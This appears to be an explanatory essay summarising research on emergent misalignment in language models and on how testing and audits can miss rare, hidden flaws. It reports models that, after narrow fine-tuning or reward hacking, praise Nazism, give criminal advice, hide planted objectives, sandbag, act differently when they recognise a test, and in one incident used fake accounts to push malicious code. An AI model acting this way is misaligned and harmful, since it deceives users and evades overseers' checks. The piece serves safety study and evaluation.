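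The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. GPT-4o had given no harmful answers before the fine-tuning, but about 20 per cent were harmful afterwards. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave criminal advice to people who asked harmless questions. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1, and lower for weaker models such as GPT-3.5. Researchers now use *emergent misalignment* to mean broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

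The 20 per cent figure depends a good deal on which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original team had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Betley and colleagues also trained several comparison models. One learned from secure code and stayed well behaved. Another learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for security holes, for instance to teach a class, and it also behaved well on the ordinary questions. A third learned to comply with harmful requests, but it didn't show the same broad misconduct. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests. These comparisons suggest that the code alone doesn't cause the spread. Betley and colleagues think the cause is the intent the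 code implies, since an assistant that secretly adds a security hole to the code of someone who asked for help is acting against that person.

"Emergent Misalignment" reports that fine-tuning on lists of numbers can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and then removed the instruction from the record. The resulting sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on these sequences gave harmful answers mostly when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

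### Learning a character instead of a rule

The leading explanation starts with pre-training. To predict human writing, a model has to predict what many kinds of people would write, including cruel and sarcastic ones, so it probably learns to represent types of character. Fine-tuning can then make insecure code more likely either by teaching the model a new rule about code or by strengthening a character it already represents, one who would sabotage code and do a lot of other harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, proposes that training strengthens such a "persona" because doing so makes the bad examples more probable, and that the rest of the character's behaviour comes with it.

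An invented example shows why training on a narrow flaw might make a model malicious in general. Suppose a model's badness is 3g + m on medical questions and 3g on all others, where g is a setting for general malice and m is a setting for malice about medicine only. The 3 reflects how much behaviour pre-training has already tied to the general setting. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice starts with both settings at zero and moves each in proportion to its effect, so g rises three times as fast as m. When g = 0.3 and m = 0.1, badness is 1 on medical questions and 0.9 on all others, although every training example was about medicine.

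Wang and colleagues found the effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misconduct than obviously wrong advice. They also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information about how to behave than a written example, so this result suggests the model already had a general way of behaving badly before the training. In their written reasoning, some of these models described themselves as having a "bad boy persona".

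The researchers then looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable topic or tone. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad examples. They strengthened each one in turn and found the ten that controlled misconduct most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

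*Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues developed in 2025 in work with Anthropic, are a simpler tool for the same purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that one starts from a plain description of a trait, such as evil. The researchers collect the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it shows the opposite, average each group and subtract:

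v = average activity (evil) − average activity (kind).

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Developers can also track how far a model moves along v during training. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors, and that steering against the shift reduced emergent misalignment.

These experiments show that a character-like feature can cause misconduct, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through such a feature. Wang and colleagues found that different training sets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and that no mixture matched the effect of any single feature.

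An experiment without fine-tuning gives the character explanation some further support. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes putting eight pieces of bad advice in a model's prompt and then asking it about other things. When the advice appeared as demonstrations of how the assistant answers, about a third of the scored replies were misaligned. When the same advice appeared as documents, about 1 per cent were. The effect apparently depends heavily on whether the model treats the bad advice as its own conduct or as something it is reading.

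### How far the misconduct spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning does not turn the model into a villain. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its internal representation of each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model tended to behave worse on prompts closer to that average. The correlation between distance and misconduct averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. In a similar comparison, models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern.

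Training examples written as code caused significantly less misconduct than examples with the same content written as requests for advice, about half as much on average. Li and colleagues also doubt that a single internal direction causes every case. When they removed the direction associated with misconduct in a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misconduct fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. When they instead removed from it the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3 per cent.

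This is good evidence against a complete change of character. It doesn't rule out a partial one, because a character that pre-training has tied more closely to some situations than to others would also show up less on subjects further from the training set. "Narrow" and "broad" are therefore matters of degree, since a model can behave badly on many subjects outside its training set and still behave well on the most distant ones.

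### Training a model to be bad only at medicine

The insecure-code models were hard to study because many of their answers made no sense. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The share of coherent answers rose from 67 to 99 per cent, which suggests that the misconduct is not just a by-product of a damaged model. The misconduct appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

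Soligo, Turner and the same colleagues then asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't simply become bad at medicine. To find out whether it could, they added a penalty to the training:

loss = error on the bad medical examples + λ × (change in behaviour on other subjects).

Ziegler and colleagues had used a similar penalty to keep GPT-2 fluent, but the penalty here applied only outside medicine. Its weight is set by λ.

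With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere. A narrow flaw is therefore possible, but it was harder to learn and less stable than a general one. The general solution fitted the medical examples better for a given amount of change to the network, which the researchers called efficiency. Small disturbances to the network also worsened its fit less. When they removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model, it drifted back towards general misconduct.

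In the invented example, too, the narrow solution needs a larger change than the general one. Penalising badness on other subjects pushes g to zero, so m has to rise to 1 by itself. If the size of a change is the sum of the squares of the two settings, the narrow solution needs a change of 1 and the general one needs 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.1.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrow solution another way, by varying how fast the model learned at different stages. They found no strong run that fitted the examples equally well and behaved better in general. This failed search is weak evidence that ordinary training rarely produces a narrow flaw. Companies that sell fine-tuning would like to allow narrow changes and block broad ones. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests four ways to do this, including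 a penalty of this type. Such methods have so far reduced the spread but not stopped it completely.

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes blending a misaligned fine-tune with an unrelated harmless one. As the harmless share grew, the broad misconduct disappeared before the narrow misconduct did. This is consistent with the claim about stability, because Soligo and colleagues compared how well two different solutions fitted the training examples, whereas the blending experiment weakened a single solution. In the invented example, badness starts at 1 on medical questions and at 0.9 on the rest. If both shrink together, the second falls below any given threshold first, leaving a model that is bad only on medical questions.

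### Failures to replicate

Fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't affect every model this way. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result with GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with two training runs each. They counted a model as affected only if insecure code made it significantly worse than secure code did. Two of the 12 met this test in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Turner and colleagues that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code has this effect only on versions specialised for coding.

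Model size can't be the whole explanation, since bad medical advice misaligned models hundreds of times smaller. The training set probably matters more. An open-ended question looks much more like a request for medical advice than a request to complete a function, so if Li and colleagues are right, misalignment from training on code should spread less.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misconduct usually appeared late in training. By stopping early, they could avoid it in every affected run and still keep an average of 93 per cent of the model's trained skill at writing insecure code. Betley and colleagues had doubted early stopping because in their runs both the skill and the misconduct kept growing. The newer study covers more models, but to stop in time, a developer has to measure general conduct during training and know what to measure.

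Researchers also disagree about how easily the misconduct can be reversed. Wang and colleagues corrected a misaligned GPT-4o with little more than a hundred examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports equally quick repairs at first, but traces them largely to a difference in answer length between the good and bad training sets. Once the lengths matched, models went back and forth between good and bad conduct as the training changed. This is a reason to be careful with claims that the effect is either permanent or trivial to undo, though it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, which came from a different model and different data.

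### Reward hacking and permission to hack

*Reward hacking* is a more realistic danger than training on insecure code, which few developers would do without noticing. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a program can exit with a success code before any test can fail. A model that discovers this trick in training then trains on thousands of rewarded examples of its own cheating.

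In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether a model that learns to hack coding tests also misbehaves elsewhere. They used coding environments that the company had used to train its real models. They taught the model about some possible hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on made-up documents, and then rewarded it for passing the tests. Once it had learned to hack, it also behaved worse on evaluations unrelated to the hacks. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was allowed, it still hacked, but its misconduct elsewhere fell substantially.

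This technique, now known as *inoculation prompting*, resembles the comparison in which users asked for insecure code. When cheating is permitted, a model can cheat without being the sort of model that betrays people, so training is less likely to strengthen a bad character.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the work with open models and got less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models and measured misconduct on six tests. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from documents, two of the four did. But the hacking didn't lead to consistently high misconduct. The worst model in the document experiment averaged 12.8 per cent across the six tests,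 mostly because it scored 65 per cent on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. In this model, the flaw had spread beyond cheating on code, but unevenly.

Giving models permission to hack didn't clearly help either. In a small comparison of six prompts, models that had received such permission had the highest rates on two of the tests. The comparison used one small model in a setting that tended to weaken the whole effect, so it is weak evidence against Anthropic's result. Wang and colleagues had also trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It showed no broad misalignment on their main questions but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

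### Repairs that leave the flaw in one context

In real training, bad examples are usually mixed with many more good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether the good examples remove the flaw or only limit where it appears. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when someone wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, didn't fall.

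The gap was larger with insecure code. When 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25 per cent when it was asked to answer in Python code. Training on helpful conversations after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, worked better. After 10,000 of these conversations, the rate was 0.41 per cent when the model was asked to answer in Python code, still about ten times the rate when it wasn't.

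Inoculation prompting also left part of the flaw in place. In one experiment, the training set included 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and GPT-4.1 models trained on it called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used that format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training brought the rate close to zero in most runs. But the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100 per cent of the time when they were given the same instruction again, and often did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The results varied a lot between runs, and a differently worded instruction worked much better.

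MacDiarmid and colleagues had also seen misconduct persist in some contexts after further safety training. So ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples tends to make a flaw broad, but efforts to correct the flaw can make it selective. Any feature the bad examples share can act as a trigger, even if nobody planted it deliberately, as they would in a backdoor.

Such a flaw appears only in certain situations, but in those situations it produces more than one kind of misconduct. When a conversation was about the sea, the model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave advice that would poison people, and other kinds of harmful advice as well.

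### Broad misconduct with intact skills

Whether these findings bear on catastrophe depends on how capable the models remain. If fine-tuning on bad examples made a model both misaligned and incompetent, Kruel could fairly count it as another chaotic failure. The early evidence was ambiguous, because misaligned models did worse on TruthfulQA, and a model can fail that test by lying as well as by not knowing the answer.

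Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured conduct and ability separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 bad training sets and tested eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that it now misbehaves every time. To measure ability, they used tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. The table gives each model's average shift, with the changes in ability and in the share of coherent answers in percentage points.

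| Model | Shift in misconduct | Change in ability | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

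Six of the eight models kept their ability to within 1.7 points, but four of those six still behaved considerably worse. Other studies also found little loss of knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a model trained to state things it had represented as false became misaligned, but its score on a broad test of knowledge stayed within about one point of the original. It scored five to eight points lower on following instructions than a model trained on true statements. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no change in knowledge after fine-tuning on a malicious character.

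Calling these models' abilities "intact" is still a little generous. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the ability tests, but far more of its answers to open questions were incoherent. Such a model could pass an exam and still be unable to carry out a long plan. Turner and colleagues achieved 99 per cent coherence, so this damage isn't inevitable, but many of the models in these experiments have some of it.

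The two most recent models in the table barely changed overall. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 on deception but by no more than 0.07 on any of the other seven kinds of misconduct, and its ability and coherence hardly changed. Deception rates were already high in all the models before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning strengthened an existing tendency. Still, this is the closest of these results to a single flaw in an otherwise sound system, and it arose without a penalty to keep it narrow.

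The experiments suggest that isolated moral flaws are unusual, though Gemma-4-31B is an exception. A model that learns to betray users in one field will often betray them in others, so it is hard to believe that a model could be kind and honest in every way except one. But most arguments about catastrophe require only that a model's skills survive while its regard for people fails, whether that failure leads to one kind of misconduct or eight.

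Links between failures change the odds that they occur together. Suppose good conduct has eight dimensions, each of which fails with probability 0.1. If they failed independently, all eight would fail together once in a hundred million cases. If one underlying change can spoil them all, that probability could be as high as 0.1, and the 19 skills in the earlier calculation would be no less likely to work. Emergent misalignment is far less uniform than that, but it shows that failures of conduct can be closely linked to one another and only loosely linked to failures of skill.

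Most of these models show little sign of having aims, which a capable system with bad aims would need. Betley and colleagues describe the misconduct as diffuse and not directed at a goal. The insecure-code model praises tyrants in one answer and recommends a crime in the next, but it doesn't pursue a goal across conversations. The casualty-seeking car, by contrast, steers towards the same result on every trip.

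## Could testing find a single hidden flaw?

Testers would quickly catch the casualty-seeking car, but a car that steers at people on only one trip in a hundred thousand, or only on streets unlike the test track, would be much harder to catch. Their chances depend partly on how many trips they run, but more on how closely those trips resemble real ones.

### What 10,000 clean trials rule out

Average scores are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters because they usually count every failure equally. Suppose one assistant gives a clumsy answer in 1 per cent of conversations, and another answers perfectly except in one conversation in 10,000, when it helps someone poison a reservoir. The second has a much better average. Testers therefore have to count disasters separately, and because they are rare, a test will often find none.

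There is a simple way to interpret a count of zero. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, where p is the failure rate. So after n clean trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day in a system used a million times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials alone can't establish that. Testers would need three million clean trials to lower the limit to one failure a day, and more than a billion to lower it to one a year.

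Long tasks make it hard to run large numbers of trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. In nine of them, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. With a flaw that common, the chance of 43 clean runs would have been about 1 in 24,000. But a flaw that appears in one run in a thousand would have about a 96 per cent chance of not appearing in 43 runs, and even 43 clean runs would only have suggested that the rate was below about 7 per cent.

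The rule of three also applies only if real use resembles the tests. Suppose a system always fails when it meets a certain trigger, which appears in one in 100,000 tests but one in 1,000 real uses. Ten thousand tests will produce no failures about 90 per cent of the time, and the testers will then conclude that a million uses would cause at most 300 failures, when the real number is about 1,000.

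If no situation is more than k times as common in real use as in the tests, a weaker limit still holds, and the failure rate is at most 3k/n. In this example k is 100, so the limit is 3 in 100, which is not very reassuring. Testers seldom know k, and if a trigger never appears in the tests, no number of clean trials gives any limit. Opponents can make k enormous, as KataGo's attackers did by steering games toward loops. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can plant a trigger that no practical choice of test inputs will hit. The same tests may also remove faults in the system's skills, which makes the remaining flaw more likely to occur in an otherwise competent system, as in the calculation with 20 dimensions.

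### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from trials without failures if they measure how close each one came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this by estimating a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model gives an unwanted response to it. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, the request's elicitation probability is 0.001, but someone who tried it once would almost certainly see a refusal.

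They then used only the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Each probability p gets a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. For many kinds of distribution, the share S of queries that exceed a high score follows a nearly straight line when plotted as a logarithm:

ln S = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten queries and extended the line to queries too rare to appear in the tests.

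Suppose, as an invented example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as queries become ten times rarer. The method assumes that this pattern continues, giving an exponent of 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore produce the unwanted behaviour about 2 per cent of the time, though none of the test queries came near that rate.

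The main experiments used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Wrong forecasts for the worst query were more often too high than too low, which is the safer mistake. Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no test instructions had made the bad answer the likelier one, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, modestly better than a cruder method's 0.18.

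The forecasts assume that the worst queries in real use are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the tests. A trigger breaks this assumption. If a model misbehaves only when a password appears, its responses to the ten most worrying queries without the password don't show how it will respond when the password is present. Jones and colleagues didn't study cases where real use differs from the tests. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the number of test queries, while popular models answer billions.

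The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, has studied a more exact version of the problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave three small models random strings of text and estimated how often each would predict a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion strings. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few to make the token likely to appear by chance.

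The best methods used *importance sampling*, which makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for it. If an input x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the altered one, then

failure rate = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) × (1 if x causes a failure, 0 otherwise)].

Suppose a failure requires an input that turns up once in a million tries. If testers make that input turn up once in ten tries instead, they will see about 6,550 failures in 65,536 runs. Counting each as 1/100,000 of a failure gives the correct rate of one in a million. But this works only if the testers already have a way to find inputs that cause failures. If the trigger were hidden too well for them to find, they would estimate a rate of zero.

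Wu and Hilton's other approach doesn't require an example of a failure. They recorded a network's internal activity just before its output, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and they calculated how many would produce the rare token. The estimates were worse than importance sampling's but better than ordinary sampling's. The method treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a network fails only when the two parts combine in an unusual way, the estimate may be very inaccurate.

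Wu and Hilton still see promise in this approach, because estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an example. The cryptographic function SHA-256, for instance, scrambles any input into 256 seemingly random bits. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can estimate how often that output should occur by treating the bits as random. A method that could do this for neural networks might estimate how likely a model is to misbehave without anyone having to find the trigger.

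Such a method is still a long way off. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens, whereas a dangerous agent would carry out long plans. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same single-token problem and divides a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, just as nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each have a combined chance of one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) covers agents, but it estimates how likely a rare event is after one fixed input, which somebody still has to choose.

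### Audits for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people who could investigate a model however they liked would find its hidden objective. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it then also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. It also learned not to disclose this when asked.

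Four teams then had three days to discover what was wrong. Three of them could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the data for suspicious documents, and some used sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI later used to find its "toxic persona" feature. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect with a model trained not to reveal its flaw.

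The audit was easier than a real one in that the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data described it in plain English. A goal that a model acquired by accident, like the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, would not be described in the training data.

AI agents can repeat these investigations cheaply. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an auditing agent, which solved it in 13 per cent of attempts. The rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models, covers 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret political loyalties. Agents found behaviour planted through documents more easily than behaviour planted through example conversations, and training the models not to disclose their hidden behaviour made it harder to find. Some tools that worked well alone were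 of little use to an agent, which didn't always use their output well.

Hidden incompetence seems harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained several models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. Another team couldn't reliably identify those models, because a model imitating a weaker one looks much like the real thing. Training on a single correct demonstration brought back the hidden skill, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

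### Models that recognise a test

Tests are also a poor sample of real use if the model can tell the two apart and behaves differently. Suppose a model passes 10,000 trials, but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 1,000 trials are then evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the model's failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the trials can't set any limit on its failure rate in real use.

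Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The usual measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

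That measures ability, and a model that can recognize a test may not do so during a task. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Models that don't reason in writing rarely mention being tested, yet *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. It also notes that an outside evaluator once declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested.

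A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed one internal representation of being tested in one of its own models, misbehaviour rose moderately. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

Research at OpenAI found the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The models with the largest gaps also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

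So a model may look worse in a test than it is, perhaps because it mistakes a safety warning for a puzzle to get around. This is mildly reassuring about those six models, but it makes the tests less useful, because a developer who doesn't know which way a test errs can't correct for the error. And a gap in ordinary success rates reveals little about a rare, disastrous act, whose rate might differ in the opposite direction.

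The same uncertainty makes progress hard to interpret, because a test score alone can't show whether a model is better trained or just recognised the test. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, and newer Claude models behaved better. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation accounts for the improvement.

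Developers can partly avoid the problem by testing on real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI described how it takes recent conversations between people and an older model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. These conversations look real, and they contain situations in roughly the proportions that occur in use, which keeps k small. But past conversations can't contain uses that nobody had thought of, or that only a more capable model makes possible. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get this kind of evidence, since the conversations are private.

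### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models are safe enough to use. In March, it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6's misalignment was very unlikely to lead to catastrophe. But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

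Its October review covered a later, broader report, in which Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

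METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low was limited capability. That would not protect against a selective failure, because a model with one is competent at almost everything else. If METR is right, this reason will weaken with each more capable model unless the tests also improve.

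### Flaws that spread are easier to notice

A flaw in a language model's conduct often spreads to other kinds of conduct, which makes it easier for testers to find. Suppose they run 1,000 trials on each of eight kinds of conduct, such as honesty and respect for privacy, and a flawed model misbehaves in one in 1,000 trials of each kind affected. If the flaw affects only one kind, they will miss it about 37 per cent of the time. If it affects all eight, and the trials are independent, they will miss it about 0.03 per cent of the time. Testers can also treat minor misbehaviour as a warning of serious misbehaviour. Emergent misalignment is a worrying finding about how models learn, but it can produce misbehaviour so obvious, such as praising tyrants when asked about dinner guests, that the model is unlikely to reach customers.

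Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, unknown misalignment throughout their behavior. For misalignment confined to particular contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be "harder to find" and more harmful than expected. For example, asking Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe model more questions about other subjects would not have exposed its flaw.

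How much this advantage matters depends on which kind of flaw is more dangerous. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani estimates an about 90 per cent chance that today's models try to do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He thinks the risk of catastrophe would exceed 10 per cent even if this stayed true of every future system, because of what they might do on the remaining inputs. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt expects more of the risk to come from systems with consistently bad goals, though he isn't confident.

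Someone also has to check the test transcripts. After the break-ins during its hacking exercises, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth break-in from January.
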